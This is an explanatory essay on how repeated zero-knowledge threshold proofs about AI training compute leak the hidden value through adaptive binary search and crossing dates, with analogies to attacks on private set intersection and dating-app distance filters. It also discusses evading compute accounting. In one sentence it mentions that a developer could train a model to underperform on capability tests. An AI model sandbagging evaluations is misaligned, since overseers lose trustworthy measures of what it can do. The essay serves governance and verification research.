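# What repeated threshold proofs reveal about secret AI compute and capability

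## What a threshold proof hides and what it reveals

A threshold attestation is a verified yes/no statement that a secret quantity is at or above, or below, a stated value. In AI governance, the usual example is training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). "Training this model took fewer than 10^26 FLOP" is a threshold attestation if someone other than the developer can check it. The developer knows the number and gives the verifier a proof. Within a country, the verifier would be a regulator, since the European Union and, for a time, the United States have attached legal duties to models above a compute threshold. Between countries, it would be another government or an inspectorate run jointly by several governments. A prudent developer assumes that the verifier will try to learn more from the proof than the statement itself.

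Disclosing the exact compute figure would be simpler than a threshold proof, but developers and states have reasons to refuse. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that companies keep their models private to protect a competitive edge. A compute figure is a smaller secret than the model itself, but a rival who has it can estimate what the run cost and what matching it would take. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that checks requiring extensive transparency could harm national security and make a race worse by speeding the transfer of technology between competitors. Ideally, a trusted third party would inspect everything and report only whether the rule holds, but Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find one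 that all major powers would accept. Cryptography and tamper-proof hardware are attempts to do without that third party.

### Commitment and zero-knowledge proof

The developer starts with a commitment, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes as locking data into a short fingerprint. Once the developer has handed over the fingerprint, it can no longer change the data, but it can later open the fingerprint at chosen places and show that the contents match. The paper discusses commitments to large tables of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). A single FLOP count needs an extra precaution because, when recorded to four or five significant figures, it has so few plausible values that a verifier could fingerprint them all and look for a match. The developer therefore mixes a long random string into the number before fingerprinting it.

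The developer then uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince the verifier that a statement about the committed data is true, without revealing anything else. A textbook construction for proving that the committed count x is below 10^26 uses binary digits. Every whole number below 10^26 fits in 87 of them. The developer computes y = 10^26 − 1 − x, commits to 87 binary digits, and proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they represent y. If x is too large, y is negative. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a very large prime number, so a negative y becomes a positive number too large for 87 digits, and the proof fails. A second set of digits shows that x itself is not negative. The verifier checks the equations using only the fingerprints, without seeing x.

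*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal guarantee that the proof reveals nothing about the hidden data "beyond the truth of the statement". There are two other guarantees. An honest developer can always produce a proof of a true statement that the verifier accepts, and a dishonest developer has only a negligible probability of getting a false one accepted.

A zero-knowledge proof still reveals the statement it proves. A verifier who accepts the proof knows that x is below 10^26, and may not have known it before. The statement can reveal a lot. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, which lets a developer prove how well a hidden language model performs, the statement gives the committed model's exact loss (a measure of prediction error) on text that the auditor picked. The proof is still zero-knowledge because the loss is part of the statement, and the weights and intermediate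 results stay hidden. A developer who wants to hide the exact loss as well has to prove a weaker statement, for instance that the loss falls within an agreed band.

The zero-knowledge guarantee also doesn't limit what several true statements imply together. Suppose a developer proves in March that x is below 10^26 and in June, to satisfy a different rule, that x is at least 5 × 10^25. Even if both proofs are flawless, anyone who has both knows x to within a factor of two. Standard zero-knowledge proofs, run one after another, reveal only that all the statements are true. How much those statements imply together depends on the chosen thresholds, which the cryptography doesn't determine.

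Refusing to give a proof does not let a developer avoid disclosure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as presumptive evidence of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. Under such a treaty, declining to prove "below" would in practice amount to answering "at or above".

### Where the number comes from

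Comparing a committed number with 10^26 is a small computation. Showing that the committed number is the true count is much harder, since a developer could commit to a false figure and then prove true statements about it. Current law leaves this gap open. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

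One remedy is to do the counting in hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case together with a "guarantee processor", a small auditable computer that watches what enters and leaves the chip and signs claims about it (and whose rules authorised parties could later update). Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out how a cluster of such devices could count the FLOP behind one model:

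- Each device begins with a power cycle, which wipes old data, then gives itself a fresh session number and sets that session's counter to zero.
- Whenever it sends data to another device, it attaches its whole log, a list of sessions with the operations that each has performed.
- The receiving device adds any session it has not seen before and, for sessions already on its list, keeps the higher count.

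These logs travel with the data, like receipts. They have to list sessions separately because running totals count work twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a running total on the first chip would be 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log for a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips in a cluster already exchange.

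The count includes every operation that could have influenced the output, even those that didn't, so it mostly errs by being too high, which is safe for a "fewer than" claim. The main loophole is outside data. A developer could finish one run, disguise its results as ordinary training data, and feed them into a new run whose count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors vouch for outside data or that the hardware accept it only after a long delay. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least thirty months.

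Data leaving the cluster can carry a signed certificate with the detailed log, which contains the exact counts. For a threshold attestation, the guarantee processors would have to sign the comparison alone. Petrie and colleagues describe such an aggregate claim, "less than X total FLOP", with the exact value hidden. Ansari classes both on-chip metering and guarantee processors as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in versions would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day a chip maker starts work, to displace ordinary chips at the frontier; devices that technicians add to existing chips could arrive sooner.

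Compute accounting requires less new hardware but more access for the verifier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets the verifier check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. For example, a centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If checked workloads account for 7 million of them, the centre must still show that the remaining 200,000 are too few for a forbidden run. The verifier can check an entry by re-running part of the declared work in a separate data centre that both sides trust not to leak it.

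An unchecked register is easy to abuse. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, a developer declares 80% of a facility's compute as inference (running finished models for users) and 20% as training, while the whole facility works on one large training run. Physical evidence can make such false declarations harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing, hashing and timestamping all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator must later match its declared workloads to the record. Power meters could also help, but they are weak evidence on their own. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that in the worst case a power reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. When the verifier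 could also re-run the declared work, under the tightest restrictions they considered, the figure fell to 0.059 times capacity.

The accounting could start early if states granted enough access, because inspectors can make up for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart still judge the overall task difficult, and call the mutually trusted data centre needed for re-running "a tall order".

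In principle, a zero-knowledge proof of training would need neither special chips nor a trusted centre. The developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that each training step ran as declared, and the operation count for the declared run follows from the steps. Such a proof covers only declared work, so it cannot rule out a second, undeclared run whose results fed into the first. The obstacle is how long proving takes. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small add-on to an existing model, takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip. That is about a thousand times as long as the step. At the same ratio, proving a 90-day training run would occupy the same machines for nearly 250 years, and the ratio may well be worse for full training, which changes every weight. Ansari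 also classes proof of training as "requires R&D".

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving a claim about the finished model instead. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses test sequences, so the developer cannot tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the result. The work does not grow with the length of the training run. At 13 billion parameters it took 131 seconds, although the benchmark covered only the model's principal operations. This kind of proof reveals nothing about the compute that went into the model, but it suits capability claims, such as "this model scores below a stated level on this test". However, a developer could train a model to underperform on tests, and Petrie and colleagues call defending against that a very difficult open problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) again gives a rating of "Requires R&D", this time to zero-knowledge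 proofs of inference, because their overhead for frontier-size models is orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof of training, and three include re-running declared workloads. As of late 2026, a developer who wanted to give a distrustful government a threshold attestation about a frontier training run would still have to rely on inspection and self-reported figures. A statement that x is below 10^26 reveals the same information about x whether it comes from an inspector's letter, a signed receipt or a zero-knowledge proof.

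### Input privacy and output privacy

Research on "structured transparency" studies how to let people use information without exposing it to misuse. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of privacy that matter here. Input privacy means that information can be processed while staying hidden from whoever processes it. Output privacy means that the person who receives the result cannot work backwards from it to learn more about the inputs. In the paper's analogy, a sealed envelope gives a letter input privacy because the postal service can carry it without reading it. Even a stronger envelope would not provide output privacy, because the recipient may still deduce from the text something the writer meant to leave out.

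Bluemke and colleagues apply the same vocabulary to AI governance, and their example of a driver's licence is close to a threshold attestation. A barman checking a customer's age has to see the whole card, including the name and address, because a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. Cryptographic tools solve it by letting the customer prove that they are above the legal drinking age without revealing their date of birth, name or address.

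Both papers list zero-knowledge proofs among the tools for verifying inputs. For output privacy, both point to a different family of tools, chiefly differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a result can reveal about the data behind it. A developer who adopts a better proof system improves input verification but not output privacy.

A threshold proof also cannot provide complete output privacy, because an answer that revealed nothing about x would be useless as evidence of compliance. Three terms are enough to describe how much an answer reveals. The prior is the set of probabilities the verifier assigns to the secret's possible values before any answer arrives. For example, a regulator might judge from chip purchases, electricity use and the model's release date that x is equally likely to be below or above 10^26. A bit is the information in one yes/no answer when both answers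 were equally likely, so this regulator gains exactly one bit by learning which is true. Leakage is the amount by which the answers improve the verifier's knowledge of the secret, usually given in bits.

Leakage therefore depends on what the verifier already believes as well as on the question. Someone already 99% sure that x is below 10^26 learns about 0.01 bits from a "yes" and about 6.6 bits from a "no", for an expected 0.08 bits. Even a small leak can expose the secret. An intelligence service that has already narrowed x to between 0.9 and 1.1 × 10^26, and thinks both halves of that range equally likely, gains one bit from the attestation, the same as the regulator, but then knows the count to within about 11%.

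## How a few yes/no answers recover an exact value

A verifier without inside knowledge can reach an equally narrow range by requesting several threshold attestations in a row, provided it may choose each threshold. The method is binary search, a version of which people use to find a name in a printed directory. They open the book in the middle, see which half must hold the name, and open that half in the middle.

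Suppose the verifier knows that the secret x lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the midpoint m between L and U.
2. Ask the developer to prove whether x is at or above m, or below it.
3. If x is at or above m, replace L with m. If x is below m, replace U with m.
4. Stop if the interval from L to U is narrow enough. Otherwise return to step 1.

Each answer rules out half of the remaining interval. The verifier does not have to break any proof, and the commitment even helps the verifier by guaranteeing that all the answers are about the same number.

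For compute, it makes sense to take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The midpoint of 10^24 and 10^28 is then 10^26, the square root of their product. On an ordinary scale, the midpoint would be about 5 × 10^27, and a verifier that halved the interval there would use its early questions on the very top of the range.

### Seven questions about one training run

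Take a verifier that knows only that x lies between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The true value, which only the developer knows, is 3 × 10^26. The search runs like this:

| Question | Threshold (FLOP) | Answer | Range that remains (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | at or above | 10^26 to 10^28 |
| 2 | 10^27 | below | 10^26 to 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.16 × 10^26 | below | 1.00 to 3.16 × 10^26 |
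| 4 | 1.78 × 10^26 | at or above | 1.78 to 3.16 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 2.37 × 10^26 | at or above | 2.37 to 3.16 × 10^26 |
| 6 | 2.74 × 10^26 | at or above | 2.74 to 3.16 × 10^26 |
| 7 | 2.94 × 10^26 | at or above | 2.94 to 3.16 × 10^26 |

The ends of the last range differ by about 7.5%. If the verifier had halved the range on a linear scale, seven questions would have narrowed it to between 2.35 and 3.13 × 10^26, a spread of 33%.

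Three more questions, at about 3.05, 3.00 and 3.02 × 10^26, narrow the range to between 2.996 and 3.023 × 10^26. Ten halvings cut the original range into 1,024 parts, each about 0.9% wide.

A verifier that wants to narrow a range of width W to one no wider than w needs log2(W/w) questions, rounded up, with both widths measured on the same scale. Here the starting range spans four factors of ten, so W is 4 on a log10 scale. A precision of 1% corresponds to w = log10(1.01), or about 0.00432, so W/w is about 926 and the verifier needs ten questions. One more question doubles the precision or allows a starting range twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, so a verifier that knew only that x lay between 10^20 and 10^28 would need eleven.

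If the developer records its count to four significant figures, there are 36,000 possible values between 10^24 and 10^28, and the search needs at most sixteen yes/no answers to find the exact one.

No sequence of yes/no questions can improve on these numbers in the worst case. There are at most 2^n possible sequences of n answers, so n answers can distinguish at most 2^n possibilities, and binary search reaches that limit. Binary search depends on every answer being correct, so noisy answers need a different analysis.

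### If the verifier must choose its thresholds beforehand

Binary search is adaptive, meaning the verifier picks each threshold after seeing the earlier answers. A verifier that has to name all its thresholds at the start learns far less, because if x is below one threshold, it is below every higher one too. The answers to n fixed thresholds show only where x falls among them, so there are n + 1 possible outcomes instead of 2^n. Ten fixed thresholds divide the range into 11 parts, compared with 1,024 for ten adaptive ones.

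Seven adaptive questions place x in one of 128 parts of the range. A fixed grid needs 127 thresholds to match that precision, one for each boundary between parts. With seven evenly spaced fixed thresholds, the verifier would learn that x lies between 1.00 × 10^26 and 3.16 × 10^26, which the adaptive verifier knew after three questions.

A realistic verifier can probably revise its thresholds between rounds of questions, but not after every answer. Even one revision gives it most of the advantage of unlimited revisions. The verifier starts with 11 thresholds, which divide the range into 12 parts, and then puts 11 new thresholds inside the part that contains x. These 22 questions place x in one of 144 parts, which would take 143 questions with a single fixed grid. With m thresholds in each of k rounds, the number of parts is (m + 1)^k. A regulator that asks about the same training run every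 year and adjusts its thresholds each time narrows the range in the same way, even if it doesn't intend to.

Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, model an adversary who queries a system that holds a secret. They prove that a non-adaptive strategy can always match an adaptive one if it may be longer by a factor of at most the number of distinct queries available. For seven adaptive questions drawn from 127 possible thresholds, this gives an upper bound of 889 fixed questions, but 127 are enough because the adversary can ask about every threshold once.

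Boreale and Pampaloni also show that with no limit on the number of questions, adaptive and non-adaptive adversaries can extract the same maximum amount of information. Adaptive questioning is therefore a danger when the list of permitted thresholds is long and the verifier can ask about only a few of them. If a law names three thresholds and the verifier may ask about all three, the order of the questions makes no difference, and the answers can leak only a limited amount.

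### Uneven priors and missing upper limits

The midpoint is the best threshold only if the verifier considers all parts of the interval equally likely. The verifier's prior will usually be uneven, and then it should choose the threshold that x is equally likely to be above or below.

Suppose the verifier gives an 80% chance to the range from 10^26 to 10^27, 10% to everything lower and 10% to everything higher, and spreads each share evenly on the logarithmic scale. Asking at 10^26 would now yield only 0.47 bits on average, because the answer has a 90% chance of being "at or above". At 3.16 × 10^26 the two answers are equally likely, so the expected gain is one bit. Continuing this way, the verifier next asks at 1.54, 2.21, 2.64, 2.89 and 3.02 × 10^26. After six answers it knows that x lies between 2.89 and 3.02 × 10^26, a spread of 4.6%. This range is narrower than the one the verifier without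 a prior reached after seven answers.

How well this rule works depends on the prior. If the count were actually below 10^26, the rule would take about ten questions to reach the precision that plain halving reaches in seven. Splitting the probability in half is also only a rule of thumb when the verifier has few questions and a specific aim. Boreale and Pampaloni show that the largest possible leakage for a given number of questions satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the best current choice in terms of the best later ones. A verifier can solve it by working backwards from the last question.

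The other refinement deals with a missing upper limit. A verifier that knows only that x is at least 10^24 can ask at 2 × 10^24, then at 4 × 10^24, and so on, doubling until the answer changes. For x = 3 × 10^26, the answer changes at the ninth question, at 5.12 × 10^26, which puts x between 2.56 and 5.12 × 10^26. Four halvings then take the range below the 7.5% spread, for a total of thirteen questions. Larger steps can take fewer questions. A verifier that multiplies by ten each time asks at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27, then needs five halvings to narrow x to between 2.94 and 3.16 × 10^26. That takes eight questions, one more than if it had known the upper limit. A developer therefore gains very little protection by not revealing how large the largest runs could be.

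### Verifiers who pool their answers

Several verifiers can split the questions between them. Suppose seven governments each have the right to one threshold attestation about the same training run. If each shares its answer before the next chooses a threshold, together they carry out the search in the table. If they choose their thresholds independently and share the answers only afterwards, those thresholds divide the range into at most eight parts. In both cases, a developer has to count the questions from all verifiers who may share answers as if one verifier had asked them.

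When proofs are published, rivals can pool the answers without having to share them with each other. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita et al., 2026) describes attestations for bank supervision that anyone can verify offline. This design clearly helps accountability, but it also lets any rival collect the answers.

Preventing verifiers from combining their answers is also hard in practice. *Swipe Left for Identity Theft* (Dhondt, Le Pochat et al., 2024), a KU Leuven study of dating apps, found that Badoo and Bumble gave each user a different identifier for the same profile, so that one attacker's accounts could not easily combine what they had learned. Bumble also let users share profiles, which undid the protection. The study also reports that attackers can easily get around rate limits by using multiple accounts. Separate identifiers would help a frontier developer less than a dating app, since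 everyone who asks about a named model knows that they are asking about the same one.

### Counting shared names

Researchers have used this kind of search against working protocols in other fields, including private set intersection. That protocol lets two organisations compare lists, such as an advertiser's customers and a platform's users, without showing each other the names. Many versions still reveal how many names the lists share, and a participant who can run the protocol repeatedly with lists of its own choosing can use that number to find out who is on the other list.

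*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022), the first study of this leak, tested two attacks in three realistic scenarios. On average, the attacks identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members of the other party's set. In the COVID-19 contact-tracing scenario, the better attack identified the tokens (the anonymous codes that phones exchange) of 25.9 infected patients in 135 runs of the protocol, or about one patient every five runs.

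*AnonPSI*, by Jiang, Du and Yan, describes an attack similar to binary search. The attacker starts with all its target names, learns how many are on the other list, and splits the targets into two groups. It asks about one group and gets the other group's count by subtraction, which halves the number of runs. If all or none of a group's names are on the other list, the attacker knows the status of everyone in it and moves on. Otherwise it splits the group again.

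The better of the two attacks, which Guo and colleagues call feature-aware, adds a prior. *Birds of a Feather Leak Together*, Tiwari's blog summary of the study, explains that in contact tracing the attacker collects tokens from people who pass its phones, notes who shows symptoms, and groups the tokens by symptom before searching. Groups of people with fever and cough are more likely to consist mostly of patients, so the search resolves them sooner. Guo and colleagues report that in this scenario the attack yielded about 1.5 times as much with the prior as without it.

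The advertising results were smaller. According to Tiwari, in one scenario 15 to 60 runs found 2.0 to 7.5 members among 512 to 2,048 targets. In another, where the system allowed one query a day, thirty days of queries found four to eight members.

These yields are a poor guide to how fast a search for a single number would go, because a set is a much larger secret. Jiang and colleagues say that the number of runs the attack needs grows with the logarithm of the number of targets, whereas Raguso, Falzon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Output*, list it as growing in proportion to the number of targets. The second claim seems more likely to hold in the general case. Among 1,024 targets there are 2^1024 possible combinations of members and non-members, and each run returns one of at most 1,025 counts, so settling every case can take more than a hundred runs. Threshold attestations on a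 single compute figure are an easier target, because ten yes/no answers are enough to place the figure in one of 1,024 parts of its range.

Jiang and colleagues also give an example where halving is not the best choice. An attacker has eight targets, knows that three of them are members, and has one run left. If it asks about four people, it learns the status of 0.57 people on average. If it asks about two, it learns 0.93, because a group of two is much more likely to be all members or all non-members. Halving is a good way to narrow down the whole secret, but an attacker who wants a few certain facts from few runs may prefer to split unevenly. Similarly, a verifier who cares only whether x exceeded a rival's figure would use its one question to test that figure.

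The attackers in this line of work follow the protocol honestly and control only their own inputs. Raguso and colleagues stress that the leakage is "intrinsic to the functionality" and does not mean that a protocol failed to provide its promised security. The same holds for threshold proofs. Raguso and colleagues also attack a related protocol that reveals the union of two lists (every name on either) but is supposed to hide which names are on both. The attacker needs only two runs, submitting half of its target names in each. Any target it left out of a run that still appears in that run's union must be on the other party's list.

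### Distance filters in dating apps

The dating-app study is closer to a threshold attestation, because the leak came from a yes/no answer about a number. Dating apps typically let users see only profiles within a chosen distance, such as a few kilometres, so the filter reveals whether a given person is within that limit.

Dhondt and colleagues tested fifteen apps, each with at least ten million downloads, as of January 2023. They used accounts that they had created themselves and collected no data on real users. Six apps gave away a near-exact position. In four of them (Badoo, Bumble, Hinge and Hily) the distance filter was the source. The attack has three stages:

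- The attacker fakes a location near the target, for example in the city that the target's profile names, and confirms that the target appears within the filter distance.
- The attacker moves the fake location outward in small steps until the target disappears from the results. At that point the distance to the target equals the filter limit.
- After doing the same in two other directions, the attacker has three positions at a known distance from the target. Three circles drawn around them cross where the target is.

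Stepping outward can take a hundred queries to find the edge to within 100 metres along a ten-kilometre line, where binary search would take seven. The researchers avoided large jumps in location partly because those might trigger detection. Their attack succeeded without the most efficient search, so a verifier's questions may reveal a developer's exact value even if they don't follow a halving pattern.

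Hiding the distance on screen did not keep it secret. Hinge and Hily did not display distances, but their filters still compared against the exact distance. Grindr let users hide their distance and always hid it in countries such as Egypt, where it considers users at high risk. The researchers still recovered it with one account by repeatedly changing the minimum-distance setting in requests to Grindr's server. The result was no more precise than a square of about 111 metres only because the app rounds coordinates before sending them to the server.

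Whether rounding protects a user's exact location depends on whether the app rounds the distance or the position. The app happn rounded reported distances to values such as 249, 499 and 999 metres. An attacker could still move until the reported value changed, which revealed the exact distance at that point. Tinder and LOVOO instead placed each user in a grid cell, one mile wide for Tinder and one kilometre for LOVOO, and calculated distances from a fixed point for that cell. Every position in a cell then produces the same answers, so repeated questions cannot distinguish them, and the researchers found no way to locate a user more precisely. Five other apps used the user's town.

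Dhondt and colleagues reported their findings to all fifteen vendors, and nine said they had deployed fixes. But that count includes fixes for every kind of leak in the study, and the evidence that rounding works comes from apps that already rounded. The equivalent for compute would be to assign x to a bin and prove statements only about the bin, instead of comparing the exact count with any threshold the verifier chooses.

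The compute used to train a finished model is in one respect easier to determine than a dating-app user's location. An attacker has to locate the user before they move, but the compute total never changes, so a verifier can spread its questions over years.

### The evidence from AI attestations

No published study appears to have measured this leak on real AI attestations. Developers do not yet give distrustful governments cryptographic threshold proofs about frontier training, so there is little to measure. Research on zero-knowledge checks of AI has mostly studied individual claims. For example, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* when a verifier can check an AI system's output while learning nothing beyond what the claim itself reveals.

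The bank-supervision design comes closest, because Uddin and colleagues address repeated attestations directly. Their system lets a bank prove that a lending model passes tests set by a supervisor, such as a limit on the gap in approval rates between white and nonwhite applicants. They reason that each pass/fail result leaks at most one bit, so T rounds of k tests leak at most T × k bits. Ten tests every quarter would leak at most 40 bits a year, which they consider far too few to reconstruct a model. They call this an upper bound and say they did not rigorously analyze what the answers reveal together.

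The bound is correct, since 40 yes/no answers cannot distinguish more than 2^40 possibilities. Forty bits are few compared with thousands of model weights, but that is the wrong comparison for a bank whose secret is one of the test results, because 40 bits can specify a single number very precisely. Suppose a supervisor knows the approval gap is between 0 and 0.16 and sets each quarter's pass mark based on the last result. Uddin and colleagues measured a gap of 0.0653 on real mortgage data. If the gap stayed there, pass marks of 0.08, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07 would place it between 0.06 and 0.07 within a year, and the answers would reveal only four bits.

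## What repeated answers over time reveal

In the bank example, the approval gap stayed the same while the supervisor moved the pass mark. In compute reporting, a law or treaty usually fixes the threshold and the developer's total grows past it. A verifier that keeps asking whether the total has passed the threshold learns when it did, and can often use that date to work out how fast the developer is computing.

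### One threshold, twelve answers

Suppose a developer proves at the end of every month for a year whether the total compute a training run has used so far is at or above 10^26 FLOP. This total never falls, so after the first "at or above" every later answer must be the same. The twelve answers can therefore form only 13 patterns, one for each month in which the first "at or above" could occur and one in which it never does. Twelve independent yes/no answers could form 2^12, or 4,096, patterns.

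Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, proves that a system without randomness can leak at most the logarithm of the number of different outputs an observer could see. Leakage is the factor by which the outputs raise the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try, expressed in bits. For 13 patterns, the limit is log2(13), or 3.7 bits. A verifier already certain that the run will cross the threshold in the fifth or sixth month gets at most one bit from the year's answers.

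The verifier learns the crossing date, just as a shop that checked a customer's age every month would learn the month they turned eighteen. How much the answers reveal depends more on the wording of the question than on how many times the verifier asks it. If the question were "Did you use at least 10^25 FLOP for training this month?", all 4,096 patterns of answers would be possible, because monthly use can rise and fall, and the limit would be twelve bits. The limit would also be twelve bits if the verifier could set a new threshold for the running total each month and so run a binary search.

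### From the date to the rate

Suppose a run starts on 1 January, and the answer for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is "below" at the end of April and "at or above" at the end of May. The run took between four and five months to reach the threshold, so it averaged 2.0 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP a month. A month has about 2.63 million seconds, so that is about 7.6 to 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP a second.

This much follows from the start date and the answers alone, but a chip count also needs assumptions about the hardware. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 FLOP per second and training achieves 40% of that, the developer used about 19,000 to 24,000 chips. If the verifier knows only that training achieves 30% to 50% of the maximum, the range widens to between 15,000 and 32,000. Most of that uncertainty is about software efficiency, so asking more often would not remove it.

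Monthly answers give a more precise rate for slow runs than for fast ones. If a run crosses the threshold in its fifth month, it took between four and five months, so the rate is uncertain by 25%. The uncertainty is only 9% for a crossing in the twelfth month, but a factor of two for one in the second month. A crossing in the first month gives the verifier a minimum rate and no maximum.

The rate also helps the verifier estimate the run's total compute. If the verifier learns from the model's release that the run in the example lasted eight months, then at a steady rate the run would have performed 1.6 to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. A single threshold attestation about the finished run would have shown only that the total was at least 10^26. The estimate is less certain than the average rate because it assumes that the rate stayed the same after the crossing. If the run crossed in the middle of the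 fifth month and the developer then doubled its computing speed, the total would be about 2.6 × 10^26.

A developer can make these estimates harder by keeping the start date secret. If the verifier knows only that the run began in January and passed 10^26 FLOP in May, the crossing took three to five months, at an average rate of 2.0 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a month. But the verifier can use the crossing of a lower threshold in place of the start date. If the same run passed 10^25 FLOP in January and 10^26 in May, it performed the 9 × 10^25 FLOP between them in three to five months, at an average rate of 1.8 to 3.0 × 10^25 a month.

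### Two thresholds and a growth rate

Over several years, a verifier may care less about one run than about the largest run a developer has completed to date, a figure that never falls. Suppose the developer reports every quarter whether that figure has reached 10^25 and whether it has reached 10^26, and the second answer changes six reports after the first. Each crossing could have happened at any time in the quarter before its report, so the crossings were between five and seven quarters apart. Tenfold growth over seven quarters is a factor of 10^(4/7), or 3.7, a year, and over five quarters it is 10^(4/5), or 6.3.

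The compute used in the developer's largest run doubles every 4.5 to 6.3 months. If that continues, its largest run will use 3.7 to 6.3 × 10^26 a year after the second crossing, and will pass 10^27 five to seven quarters after it passed 10^26. The forecast is less precise further out. Two years after the crossing, the range is 1.4 to 4.0 × 10^27, a factor of nearly three.

Another crossing improves the estimate because the uncertainty about the dates, still at most one quarter either way, applies to a longer period. If the answer for 10^27 changes twelve reports after the answer for 10^25, the hundredfold growth took between eleven and thirteen quarters, which puts the annual factor between 4.1 and 5.3.

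These figures assume smooth growth, but the size of the largest run to date rises in steps, one for each record-breaking model. A developer whose models went from 9 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^25 and then, six quarters later, to 1.1 × 10^26 would produce the same pair of crossing dates. Its compute would have grown by only 22% in those six quarters, not by the factor of ten that the verifier inferred. A verifier with only two crossing dates can't tell these cases apart, so the inferred growth rate is only a rough guide until it has more dates or other evidence. The same caution applies to the dates when a developer announces that its models have reached successive capability levels.

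### How leakage accumulates

Each additional report gives the verifier less information than the one before. With one threshold and n reports there are n + 1 possible patterns, so extending monthly reports from one year to two raises the number of patterns from 13 to 25 and the limit on information from 3.7 to 4.6 bits. With two thresholds, the verifier sees a pair of crossing dates in order. Twelve reports allow 91 such pairs, or 6.5 bits, and 24 reports allow 325, or 8.3 bits. Doubling the number of reports therefore adds roughly one bit for each threshold. For the question about monthly use, by contrast, every report can add a full bit.

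Mestel proves that in a wide class of systems, the maximum leakage over n steps grows either at most in proportion to log n or in proportion to n, and never at a rate in between. In these systems, Alice holds a secret and Bob tries to learn it. At every step, each of them chooses an input and receives an output. The theorem requires a system with a finite number of internal states, no randomness, and an output at every step, so that even silence shows that time has passed. When growth is at most logarithmic, the leakage approaches k × log n for some whole number k. If k is zero, the leakage stops growing. Mestel also gives an efficient algorithm that determines which case applies and finds k.

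Reports on a running total fit this description. A machine with two states, "not yet crossed" and "crossed", can produce the answers, and the developer chooses only when to move from one to the other, so k = 1. Two thresholds give k = 2, as in Mestel's example of a shared computing resource that Bob may use until Alice claims it. Once Alice stops using it, it goes back to Bob for good. She chooses when to start and stop, so over n steps she has about n²/2 choices, and the leakage approaches 2 log n. Reports on monthly use resemble Mestel's simplest case of linear leakage, a relay that passes every message from Alice to Bob.

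Mestel calls logarithmic leakage "safe" and linear leakage "dangerous" in the limited sense that, against a long cryptographic key, logarithmic leakage speeds up exhaustive guessing only a little, while linear leakage speeds it up exponentially. Mestel adds that logarithmic leakage will not count as safe in every situation. Training compute is an example, since the binary search needed only ten bits to reach 1% precision and 4.6 bits are a large part of that. The theorem also describes only the long run, so it doesn't settle a developer's worry about the first dozen reports.

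The theorem also does not cover probabilistic systems, so it gives no guarantee about schemes that add noise to a stream of answers. Mestel lists the growth of leakage in these systems as an open problem, and conjectures, but does not prove, that the same division between logarithmic and linear leakage holds for systems with additional users.

### Secrets that keep changing

*Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets*, by Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues, uses a series of small games to test whether changing a secret protects it by making old answers out of date. For each game, a program computes the attacker's best strategy and its expected success.

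In the basic game, a drug dealer hides a stash in one of eight places. The police can watch one place at each step, and eventually they raid one. If the dealer moves the stash to a random place every four steps, the chance that a raid succeeds rises between moves and drops after each one, because the police are again less certain where the stash is.

This protects the dealer only if the police must raid on a fixed day. Mardziel and colleagues prove that an attacker who can choose when to attack never does worse for having more time. Suppose the police have watched three of eight places without finding the stash. An immediate raid has a one-in-five chance of success. If they wait until the stash has moved and then watch one place, they have a one-in-eight chance of seeing it there and can otherwise guess among the other seven, which gives them a one-in-four chance overall. Waiting is better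 even though the move makes everything they learned before it worthless. Similarly, a rival of an AI developer can often choose when to act on what it knows.

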